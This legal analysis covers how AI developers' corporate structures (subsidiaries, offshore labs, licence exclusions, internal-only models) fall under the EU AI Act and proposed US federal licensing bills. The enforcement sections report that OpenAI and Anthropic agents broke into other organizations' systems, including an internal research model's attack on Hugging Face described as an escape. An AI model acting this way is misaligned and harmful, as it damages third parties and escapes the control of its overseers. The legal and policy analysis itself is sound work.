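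The Commission's rule for supply outside the Union concerns models built into AI systems, so it applies less clearly if P sells only raw access to the model through an API. On a strict reading, S has not sold anything in the Union under its own name, and P has neither developed the model nor had it developed. The Commission would probably reply that S supplied the model to P for distribution in the Union. It could also treat P's interface, with its filters and user accounts, as an AI system.

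Some duties begin before the sale. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main training run starts. If P plans to sell S's model in Europe, P should send the notification before S finishes training, and perhaps before S starts. If P claims that it decided on European sales only later, contracts with European customers or an advertised launch date might contradict it.

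### A separate company for European sales

A parent company could set up a subsidiary in Dublin to sell its model in the EU. If the subsidiary sells the model under the parent's name, the parent remains the provider and the subsidiary is only its sales office.

If E uses its own brand, P still makes the model available to a company in the Union, so P is the provider on the Commission's reading. The transfer seems to count as a supply even though P and E belong to the same group. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, requires only an agreement between two legal persons to transfer ownership or some other right in a product. P and E are separate legal persons and would need a licence agreement between them.

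The group would do better to have E commission the model. E would sign a development contract with P, pay for the training and sell the model under E's brand, which matches the words "has a model developed". This would be believable if E had its own management and enough European revenue to pay for a training run. If E had six salespeople and paid P with money P had lent it, the Commission could say that the contract did not describe what happened. In some fields, EU courts also refuse to grant advantages obtained through abusive arrangements. In Halifax (2006), the Court of Justice held that a business could not recover value-added tax through transactions whose essential aim was a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of the rules. No court has applied that principle to the AI Act's definition of a provider.

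If E became the provider, it would need a great deal from P:

- **Documentation.** E must describe the model's architecture, training methods, data sources, computing power and energy use, together with its test results.
- **Copyright.** E's copyright policy and its summary of the training content would depend on P's data. If P has already trained the model, E cannot change what P collected.
- **Systemic risk.** P's engineers in the United States would have to do most of the testing and risk reduction, and protect the weights and the data centre that holds them.

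E can meet these duties because P can order its staff to cooperate. Legal responsibility would then move to Dublin while the work stayed in San Francisco.

An unrelated reseller, R, has to obtain the same help by contract. If R is the provider of the model, P does not owe it the information that providers must give to companies building on their models. The Commission's main powers to demand documents and access to the model are also directed at R, as the provider. R could be willing to cooperate fully with the Commission but unable to show how P trained the model. If R does not secure P's records before signing, it might take on duties that it cannot perform.

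| Arrangement | Likely provider of the model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| S trains for P; P sells under its own name | P | None if S acted on P's behalf |
| S trains independently; P builds the model into its chatbot | S, or P if S excluded the Union | The Act's definition fits neither company exactly |
| P supplies E in Dublin; E sells under its own brand | P | Whether a transfer within a group is a supply |
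| E commissions the model from P and sells it | E, if the commission is genuine | E may have no money or staff of its own |
| P supplies unrelated R in the Union | P | R may do the selling without P's records |
| P supplies D in Toronto and excludes the Union; D sells there | D | D cannot document training it did not see |

### A representative in the Union

Under Article 54, a provider outside the Union must appoint by written mandate an authorised representative in the Union before it places a model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, and keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years. The AI Office can address the representative instead of the provider. If the representative believes that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

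This removes the difficulty American states have in delivering legal papers to S or Q, if the company makes the appointment. It helps less with collecting money, because fines for breaching the model rules fall on providers. The EU's medical device rules go further by making a foreign manufacturer's representative jointly liable for defective devices if the manufacturer has not met its duties.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk. Q's model took 2×10^26 operations to train, 20 times the systemic-risk threshold, so Q would need a representative even if it charged nothing.

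P could remain the provider and appoint E as its representative. E's staff in Dublin might do much the same work as if E were the provider. The choice matters most for the maximum fine.

### Whose turnover sets the fine

Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a provider with turnover of €500 million or less. The table compares E with the groups that might own it, treating P's $2 billion as €2 billion for simplicity.

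| Turnover that counts | Amount | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| E alone, in its first year | €0 | €0 | €15 million |
| E alone, after a year of European sales | €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| P's whole group | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| A technology group the size of the largest | €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion |

The Act's wording favours counting only the provider's own turnover. Article 101 refers to providers and "their" turnover, and a provider is a single legal person or body. Article 99, which covers fines for AI systems, uses the word "undertaking", which in EU competition law can cover a parent and its subsidiaries together. The Commission would probably argue that models should be treated the same way, because otherwise the largest groups could reduce their maximum fine from billions to €15 million by setting up a subsidiary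 in Dublin to act as the provider.

The structure would save P's group at most €45 million per fine, and it would cost money to set up because E would have to hold enough rights and records to act as a genuine provider. A group with a turnover of €300 billion could save almost €9 billion per fine, which would justify an expensive reorganization.

But the smaller limit on fines does not protect the group's European sales. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, whatever the provider's turnover. If E earned €100 million a year from the model, a two-month withdrawal would cost it about €17 million in sales, more than the maximum fine. A licensing authority with the power to refuse permission to sell could impose similar losses on E, so the size of the company named on the licence would matter less.

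### Licences that exclude the Union

To get D's Canadian revenue without any European duties, P might add a licence term forbidding use in the Union. D might then sell its assistant in France anyway. The Commission's guidelines do not specify how P must express the exclusion or what P must do when a customer ignores it.

The easier part is the scope of the term, which has to cover distribution, use and integration into other products. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 (2024), a family of models with downloadable weights, denied companies and individuals based in the Union the rights to its models that process images. But the policy expressly allowed end users there to use products containing those models. D, as a Canadian company, could have sold such a product in France without breaking the policy, which would therefore probably not pass the Commission's test. Tencent, a Chinese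 developer, used a broader term in its licence for Hunyuan-Large (2024). The licence did not apply in the Union and forbade use of the model or its output there.

P's conduct could still undermine a well-drafted exclusion. If P runs the model on its own servers, it may see that thousands of D's requests come from France. If it also provides support in French and takes a share of D's European sales, the exclusion doesn't look unequivocal. P would reply that it excluded the Union in writing and that D broke the contract. That answer is persuasive if P published the weights, because it then can't control where people use them, but much weaker if P could cut off D's access and chooses not to.

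In Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof (2010), the Court of Justice considered a similar question about websites, namely when a business directs its activities to consumers in another member state. It looked at evidence such as the languages and currencies on offer and telephone numbers with an international code. The Commission could use the same kinds of evidence against P, although the case concerned where consumers could sue, not who had placed a product on the market.

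For the exclusion to be safe, P would therefore need a broad written ban, no European billing or marketing, and a record of ending contracts with customers who broke the ban. If P runs the model, it would also need to block access from the Union. The ban would have to be in place before D's first European sale, because a ban added later would not have excluded that sale. If P's customer is its own subsidiary E, almost no wording would be enough, because P could stop E's sales by instructing E's managers.

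When the exclusion works, D has the same problem as R but is less likely to solve it. P has no duties in the Union and may refuse to give D the training records for fear that cooperating will look like consent. If P refuses, D must leave the European market or break the law. The French users might still have the model, but only D would be answerable for it.

### Modified models

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the new version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

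The table returns to A, which trained a model, and B, an unrelated company that modified it.

| A's original training | One third of it | B's modification | Does B become a provider if it sells the result in the Union? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8×10^26 | 0.27×10^26 | 0.4×10^26 | Yes |
| 1.5×10^26 | 0.5×10^26 | 0.4×10^26 | Probably not |
| 1.5×10^26 | 0.5×10^26 | 10^22 | No |
| Unknown, but the model has systemic risk | 3.3×10^24, a third of the legal threshold | 4×10^24 | Yes |

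In the first row, B might owe no duties under SB 53. In the EU, A is already the provider of a model with systemic risk if it has placed the original on the market, and B is the provider of the modified version. The EU rule exempts the small firm in the third row, which adapts a model for legal documents, without anyone having to decide whose operations count.

The last row applies when B can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it. If A's model took 0.8×10^26 operations and B knew it, B could use almost 2.7×10^25 before exceeding the threshold. If B didn't know the figure and couldn't estimate it, B would exceed the threshold at an eighth of that amount. B therefore has good reason to ask A or make an estimate, and A can help by publishing the number.

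For most models, a modifier's duties cover only the modification, so B would document its own changes and data. If A's model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that B's version does too, and B must notify the Commission and meet the full duties to assess and reduce risk. The Commission reasons that A could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

P could try to stay below the one-third threshold by dividing the work among subsidiaries. Suppose A's model took 0.9×10^26 operations and three of P's subsidiaries in turn add 0.25×10^26 each. Each addition is less than a third of the original, but together they come to 0.75×10^26, or 83% of it. Since P has the whole modification developed, the Commission could easily add the stages together. It could also ignore the threshold and show that the finished model is significantly more capable. Three unrelated companies that each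 improved the previous one's model would be harder to deal with, because possibly none of them made a significant change alone.

The rule covers only modifiers that are separate from the original provider and do not act on its behalf. If S fine-tunes P's model for P, the result is still P's model, however much computing power S uses. The Commission regards everything from the main training run onward as part of one model's lifecycle, so moving the later stages to Singapore does not create a new model with a new provider.

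The EU's rules are more lenient on distillation. A developer does not have to count the operations that trained the teacher model toward the student model's total, but it must count those the teacher used to produce training data that isn't public. If S keeps the teacher to itself and P sells a student trained with 2×10^25 operations, the student is below California's threshold but at twice the EU's, so P must meet the duties for models with systemic risk. Whether the teacher itself must comply depends on how the Act applies to internal use.

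### Models that the group keeps for itself

Even if a company does not sell its model, the Commission lists it as placed on the EU market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the duties should not apply if the company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

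S's teacher model could fall under the first part, because P could not have made the student without it and P sells the student to Europeans. P would answer that a tool used once to build a product is different from a process needed to provide it each day. A clearer case is an unreleased model that checks every answer from P's public chatbot before a customer sees it. An internal model that only helps P's researchers plan experiments is probably outside the Commission's example, even if it makes their work much faster.

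The legal basis for the Commission's position is open to challenge. The Act defines making available as a supply on the Union market, and a company doesn't ordinarily supply something to itself. Recitals can help a court interpret an article but can't extend it beyond its wording. But the same recital provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which suggests that the legislature didn't want developers to avoid those duties by using their strongest models only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four interpretations under which the Act covers internal use and tests them against objections based on the Act's scope and research exceptions. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) concludes that companies cannot assume an in-house model is out of scope.

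S can also argue that the exceptions for research apply. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. If S uses its model only to run experiments in Singapore, both exceptions may apply. They are harder to rely on once P's other departments use the model for ordinary business.

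Article 2(8) is also in tension with the Commission's view that duties to assess risk begin with the main training run. One reading that reconciles them is that P may test freely before release, but once it places the model on the market, it must be able to show that it managed the risks throughout development. The Act would then not cover a model that P never places on the market, unless the Commission's broader view of internal use prevails.

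### Output that reaches the Union

Article 2(1)(c) also applies the Act to providers and deployers outside the Union when people use the output of their AI system in the Union. A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system in its work. Suppose S runs a system in Singapore to write market reports, which S emails to clients in Germany. The clients never have access to the system, but they use its output in the Union.

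Article 2(1)(c) refers to AI systems, not general-purpose AI models. S must therefore follow any rules the Act sets for that kind of system, but the provision's text does not require S to document the underlying model or assess its systemic risk. Those duties can arise only under Article 2(1)(a), which requires the model to be placed on the market.

The Commission's example of internal use could close this gap. S uses its model in an internal process that is essential to a service for clients in Germany, so the Commission could say that S has placed the model on the market. If the Court of Justice read the definition more narrowly, S could sell services based on its frontier model throughout the Union without having any duties as a model provider. This would suit a consultancy or research service better than a company whose customers want to use the model themselves.

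### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments did not change Article 2(1) or the definitions of provider and placing on the market, so the analysis of P's structures stays the same. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the law delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on their type, and did not roll back anything already in force. A week after the amendments took effect, Stan (2026) described the Commission's new powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and the maximum fine for model providers was still the same.

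One amendment does concern corporate groups. The AI Office already supervised AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, but if S was the provider of the model and P of the chatbot, a national authority might have supervised the chatbot. The new Article 75(1) gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervision when both providers belong to the same undertaking, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and regulated products. For most of its systems, P can no longer obtain a different supervisor by dividing the model and the chatbot between subsidiaries.

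The amendment doesn't make either P or S responsible for the other's duties. It may even help E argue for a low maximum fine, since it distinguishes a provider from the other companies in its undertaking. That would suggest that "provider" alone means one company. The Commission could respond that the legislature was only dividing work between authorities and had no reason to address fines.

The AI Office also gained powers to inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises, but only premises in the Union. Inspectors could visit E in Dublin, where they might find sales contracts and copies of the technical documents, but they could not enter S's data centre in Singapore.

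### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office received its powers over model providers on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for foreign providers, reports that the office expects providers to have prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, confirmed that the requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright but did not name the companies.

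Two of them were OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during the summer. One of these break-ins was the attack on Hugging Face that also appears in California's complaint against OpenAI. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Both companies are American, so the office has not treated a foreign headquarters as an obstacle.

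The cases may settle how far the rules cover models that a developer is still testing. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the research exception exempts such testing from the Act. The Commission could reply that an agent attacking real companies is no longer in a laboratory, and Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines that phrase as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, which fits a planned trial better than an escape.

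The Commission has a stronger case if the internal model was an earlier version of one that OpenAI later sold in Europe, because the internal model is then part of the lifecycle of a model on the market. If OpenAI never meant to sell it, the Commission has to rely on its view of internal use. A decision in OpenAI's favour would let S keep a powerful model outside the EU's rules by training it, using it for research and never offering it to a European customer.

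The reported steps so far are requests for information, not fines or recalls. At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall from the market would do very little about a model that only its developer uses. The Commission would instead have to threaten the products that the company does sell in the Union, but the Act gives it no general power to withdraw one model because of a breach involving another.

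## Who would need a licence under the US federal proposals

The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but providers don't need its consent to release one. No US federal statute requires government consent for a release either. Several members of Congress want to require it, and the Trump administration already reviews new models in a process somewhat like licensing. P's group could use S to avoid some of these schemes but not others, depending on how each scheme defines a developer and whether it controls a model's release, training or internal use.

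### From voluntary review to required approval

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. It established voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot make private companies seek approval unless a statute gives the president that power. Even so, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework for the reviews, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

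It would be hard for P to restructure to avoid a test it has never seen. If officials want to examine a model that S trained, they can ask P for it, whatever the group's legal structure. P has reason to agree if it wants government contracts or good relations with the agencies. S could refuse more easily if it had no American parent and no business with the government. Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, P could face conflicting requirements from Washington and the European Commission, which can demand access to a model for evaluation.

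Senator Adam Schiff of California proposed a formal licence in his MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the Act as a full licensing regime under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. They say it would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) would intervene earlier. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft about two weeks later. As Hashim and colleagues explain, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy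 them internally or to customers. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a developer's models improve or how many resources the developer puts into them. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would license auditors instead of developers. The largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization. A developer could release a model without approval, but the Secretary of Commerce could stop it with an emergency order.

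Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, so drafters have a chance to correct definitions in all three that would let a restructured company avoid coverage.

### The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The July text defines a frontier developer as an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trained a frontier model or "initiated the training of" one (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The computing threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as in California.

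The bill copies most of California's definition but omits the requirement that the developer itself use the computing power. In California, a parent that orders a subsidiary to train a model can argue that it never used the computing power itself. Under the July text, only the amount of computing power used in training matters, so P would be a frontier developer if it initiated S's run, even if S paid for every machine. However, California covers a company that "intends to use" enough computing power, whereas the July text defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company halfway through a run could therefore argue that no frontier model exists yet.

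The bill's commerce requirement applies to the model as well as the developer. A frontier model must be a "foundation model", which the bill defines as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". S might therefore do business with Americans regularly and still not be a frontier developer if its model has no commercial link to the United States.

The definition of a frontier developer changed before July and may change again. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had over $50 million in revenue. A laboratory with no sales would have had no obligations under that draft, however powerful its models. The July text applies the revenue test only to its higher tiers, so such a laboratory would at least have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety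 incidents.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte, who led the July version with her, has not formally joined the new one. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in force. The July bill aimed to displace the state laws, so a company that avoided the federal definition could have avoided the state duties as well. Under the revised bill, it would still face state duties in California, New York and Illinois.

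### Revenue and spending over three years

The July text has two higher tiers, and a company must pass both a revenue test and a spending test to enter either. Over the preceding 36 months, a large frontier developer and its affiliates must have had total revenue of over $50 million and spent a total of at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A company has to recalculate its totals on the first day of every month.

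Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it, and register with the Commerce Department. Very large developers would also have to give a licensed verification organization continuing access to their records. The penalty would be up to $1 million a day for each violation.

The table compares the July tiers with California's $500 million revenue test. Each company has trained a frontier model and has no other affiliates. All except N have had the same figures for three years.

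| Company | Revenue | AI spending | California | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's group | $2 billion a year | $1 billion a year | Large | Large |
| N, after an independent start | $300 million a year | $1.2 billion a year | Not large | Large after 10 months |
| A laboratory with no sales | $0 | $1 billion a year | Not large | Not large |
| A supermarket group | $3 billion a year | $100 million a year | Large | Not large |
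| A leading AI company | $20 billion a year | $15 billion a year | Large | Very large |

N, the spun-out company, shows why counting expenditure is useful. It earns $25 million a month and spends $100 million, so it passes the revenue test after three months and reaches $1 billion of spending after ten. It would then have 90 days to publish its framework, unless the bill had become law less than a year earlier. Under California's law, N could keep training models indefinitely without being classed as a large developer.

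The spending test also leaves out the supermarket group, unlike California's test. But a company must meet both tests to enter the higher tiers, so the laboratory with no sales stays out of them even if it raises billions from investors. Congress could cover the laboratory by requiring either test instead of both, but the supermarket group would then count as large again. A test based on spending alone would cover the laboratory and leave out the supermarket group.

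Only amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce" count as AI spending. The Supreme Court has read "foreign commerce" in another statute to mean commerce directly involving the United States. If subsidiary S pays a Singaporean company $900 million for computing while parent P spends $400 million in San Francisco, P could argue that the group's AI spending is only $400 million. The argument fails if S rents the machines from an American cloud provider or buys American chips, as most frontier developers do.

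Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so the law's coverage could only shrink unless Congress amended it. They would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and consider improvements in algorithms, but more efficient algorithms are normally a reason to lower the computing threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below 10^26 operations.

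### The missing direct subsidiary

The July text's definition of "affiliate" appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it covers only indirect control. An affiliate is an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", one that the other entity controls through that intermediary, or one under common control with it through that intermediary. State definitions cover both direct and indirect control.

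A parent company, P, and its subsidiary, S, are affiliates if P owns S through a Luxembourg holding company, but not if P owns S's shares directly. P could therefore take S out of its group by removing the holding company, which would require only a few documents.

Suppose a parent company, P, directly owns a subsidiary, S, and funds it by buying new shares in it, so that S has no revenue. S then spends $5 billion on training. On the literal reading, S does not meet the revenue test and so is not a large developer. P has enough revenue to meet the test but could argue that buying shares is an investment, not AI spending. If that argument succeeded, neither company would need a safety framework, although the group had spent five times the spending threshold.

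A court might refuse to read the definition this way, because Congress would have no reason to cover a subsidiary's subsidiary but not the subsidiary itself. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the tiers as "measured with affiliates" and mentions no exception for direct ownership. The bill has other drafting slips, such as references to lettered subsections in a list that uses numbers.

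P could respond by citing Lamie v. United States Trustee (2004), in which the Supreme Court refused to restore words that Congress had apparently dropped from a bankruptcy statute by mistake, because the remaining text was awkward but still had a plain meaning. P could also argue that a company facing penalties of $1 million a day deserves clear notice of who must comply. The government has the better case, since the result here is much stranger than the one in Lamie. Still, adding the words "directly or" would settle the point without a lawsuit.

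The emergency powers don't depend on a developer's size, so a group could not avoid them by splitting up. According to the summary, the Secretary could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, or $900 million for one violation lasting 90 days.

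But these orders apply to developers, so they may not cover a company that buys a model from its developer. Suppose P bought finished weights from S and has never trained, or started training, a qualifying model. The Secretary could order S to stop deploying the model, but P could argue that it may keep selling access to its own copy because it is not a frontier developer. A licence attached to the model, which any company would need before releasing it, would avoid this problem.

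### Access by American users

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a Senate bill with a simpler test for a model's connection to the United States. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) covered a model only if it was "accessible to users in the United States". The model also had to exceed 10^26 operations and be either broadly capable or designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations.

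The bill defined a developer as anyone who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" such a model, including by "taking steps to initiate a training run". It had no revenue or spending test, so P could not have reduced its duties by splitting its group. Even a small firm that fine-tuned a covered model would have been a developer, however little computing power it used.

Before deploying a model, a developer would have had to run a government-designed evaluation and submit the results. An office in the Commerce Department could then begin a review, finish it within 90 days and prohibit deployment if the model posed insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary. This falls slightly short of a licence because the office would not have had to review every model.

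The access test is hard to apply to a review that takes place before deployment. Nobody outside the company can normally use the model at that stage, so P could claim that the model was not yet "accessible to users in the United States" and that no duty had begun. A court would probably reject this claim, because accepting it would mean that the review almost never applied. The court could count P's employees as users or treat planned access as enough. The drafters could have avoided the question by covering a model that its developer "makes or intends to make" accessible.

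Using an offshore subsidiary would also have created more records. The bill would have required sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to collect information on foreign customers, including where they would use the product and who ultimately owned them. A foreign branch of P would have counted as American because a branch is part of the same company. S is a separate company organized under Singaporean law, so it would have been a foreign customer, and its suppliers would have had to record that P owned it.

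### When a federal statute applies abroad

Federal courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States, and their presumption is stricter than California's. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in Morrison v. National Australia Bank (2010), holding that a statute does not apply abroad unless it clearly indicates that it does. Australian shareholders who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued under the main American law against securities fraud, alleging that the bank's Florida subsidiary had inflated the value of its business. The law's definition of interstate commerce mentioned foreign commerce, but the Court held that this general reference was not enough.

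A serious difficulty for the FRONTIER Act is that, after Morrison, its phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" does not show that Congress means to regulate training in Singapore. The phrase shows only that Congress is using its constitutional power over commerce.

In RJR Nabisco v. European Community (2016), the European Community and 26 of its member states sued an American tobacco company under RICO, the federal law against organized crime, alleging that it took part in a money-laundering scheme. The decision turned the rule into two steps. A court first asks whether the statute clearly applies abroad. If it does not, the court identifies the statute's "focus", the conduct it mainly regulates, and asks whether that conduct took place in the United States.

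RICO partly passed the first step because it punishes patterns of other crimes, some of which Congress had expressly applied to acts abroad. But the Court still required the criminal enterprise to affect commerce directly involving the United States. P could use this reading of "foreign commerce" to exclude S's spending in Singapore.

At the second step, effects in the United States are not enough. In Abitron v. Hetronic (2023), an American maker of remote controls sued European companies for using its trademarks, mostly on products sold outside the United States. A majority held that trademark law applied only where the defendants used the marks in American commerce, even if foreign sales confused American customers. By the same reasoning, the government could not bring S's training under the FRONTIER Act merely by showing that an escaped model could harm Americans.

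Congress can overcome the presumption if it writes clearly. Existing statutes offer several models:

- **Effects.** A month after Morrison, Congress let federal courts hear government fraud cases about conduct abroad with a "foreseeable substantial effect" in the United States. It put these words in a section on the courts' jurisdiction, which gave defendants room to argue that the fraud law itself had not changed.
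- **Nationality or a domestic act.** The Economic Espionage Act applies abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone commits an act that furthers the crime in the United States. S is not American, but P's decision in San Francisco to order the training could be such an act.
- **Control.** Congress could make an American company responsible for training by any foreign company it controls. This would cover S for as long as P controlled it, but not an independent N incorporated abroad.

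Even with clear wording, the government would need a court with power over S, although a federal court can sometimes establish that power by counting S's dealings with the whole country instead of a single state. American evaluators couldn't enter a laboratory in Singapore without the consent of Singapore's government or the laboratory's owner.

### A subsidiary with no American customers

Suppose S trains its model in Singapore with its own engineers, blocks American users and sells throughout Asia. The 2024 bill would not have covered the model, because nobody in the United States could use it. S would need its block to work reasonably well. If thousands of Americans got around it with software that hides their location, officials could say the model was accessible, whatever S intended.

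Under the July FRONTIER Act, S probably operates in foreign commerce, since it would struggle to build a frontier model without American chips or money from P. But the model must also be available or in use in that commerce. A sale from Singapore to Indonesia crosses a border but doesn't directly involve the United States. If the courts applied the RJR Nabisco reading, S's model would not count as a frontier model. S would lose this argument if P's staff used the model in San Francisco.

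Even if S were a frontier developer, the presumption would protect its sales in Asia. A transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, so deployment is probably the focus of that duty. S deploys the model abroad. The same reasoning should apply to MONITOR's approval requirement unless Congress expressly covers foreign releases. If the final bill covered foreign releases by companies that Americans control, P would gain nothing by having S release the model.

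Giving up American customers is expensive, but a group need not do it permanently. If a US review of a model took 90 days, S could start selling in Asia at once and P could follow in the United States after approval. If approval were refused, the group would lose only its American sales. A licensing authority would therefore have less leverage over a group with most of its customers abroad.

This plan works only if S keeps the weights on its own servers. If S publishes them from Singapore, Americans can download them within minutes, which makes the model accessible in the United States. The 2024 bill expressly treated an open-source release as deployment. The government could penalize S for the release but could not retrieve the downloaded copies.

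### A subsidiary that keeps its model

S could instead use the model only inside its own laboratory. The 2024 bill would not have applied then either, because it defined deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". A requirement for approval before release, as in MONITOR, would not apply unless S released the model.

The other two bills also cover internal use. SAFE AI requires tests before internal deployment, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can restrict internal use and development. Concern about unreleased models grew after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

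If P's engineers in San Francisco use S's model, these powers could apply without raising any question of foreign conduct. S would probably be deploying the model by making it available to P in the United States, even if P argues that the model is not its own. If all the use takes place in Singapore, a court would have to find clear words extending the statute abroad. The phrase "internal use" alone is not enough, since it does not specify where the use takes place.

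S would have to work without P's engineers, or at least without letting them use the model directly. P could still benefit indirectly. For example, S might use its model to discover a better training method and email it to P in San Francisco without giving P access to the model. The July FRONTIER Act has no clear rule for this case, although P would have to report on any new frontier model that it built with the method and deployed.

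### Bans on release, training and internal use

The table shows the likely results if Congress adds no wording about conduct abroad. It assumes that S's own staff train and run the model in Singapore and that its only users in the United States are the customers in the first case.

| Scheme | S sells to Americans | S sells only in Asia | S uses the model only in its laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
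| MONITOR: approval before release | Needs approval | Probably needs none | Needs none |
| 2024 bill: officials may prohibit deployment | Officials could refuse | Outside the bill | Outside the bill |
| SAFE AI: tests before internal or external deployment | Must pass tests | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: emergency orders | Secretary could stop American sales | Probably outside | Probably outside |

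A ban on unapproved release is the hardest rule to avoid for a company that needs American customers. Moving the training, the weights or the parent company abroad makes no difference, because the sale still takes place in the United States. Congress, like a state, could also ban app stores and business customers from dealing in an unlicensed model.

A ban on training without a licence would be much easier to avoid. None of the bills clearly contains one, but CAISI's power under SAFE AI to limit the resources used in development comes close. If CAISI capped P's computing power, P could have S do the next training run in Singapore unless the cap covered P's subsidiaries. A cap only on training in the United States would give every developer a reason to build its data centres elsewhere, and officials would then know less about the models than they do now.

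Controls on internal use fall between these two. They are effective if the company wants its American staff to use the model, as most American developers do, but weak against a self-contained laboratory abroad.

Congress could regulate training indirectly by refusing to approve the release of any model whose developer had not met certain safety standards during training, wherever the training took place. S could ignore those standards in Singapore, but it could not then sell the model to Americans. The presumption should not prevent this, because the law would regulate an American sale. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, took a similar approach. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the bill would prohibit deployment "in interstate or foreign commerce" unless the developer complied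 with a federal testing programme. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, so S would have to disclose its Singapore records if it wanted to sell in the United States.

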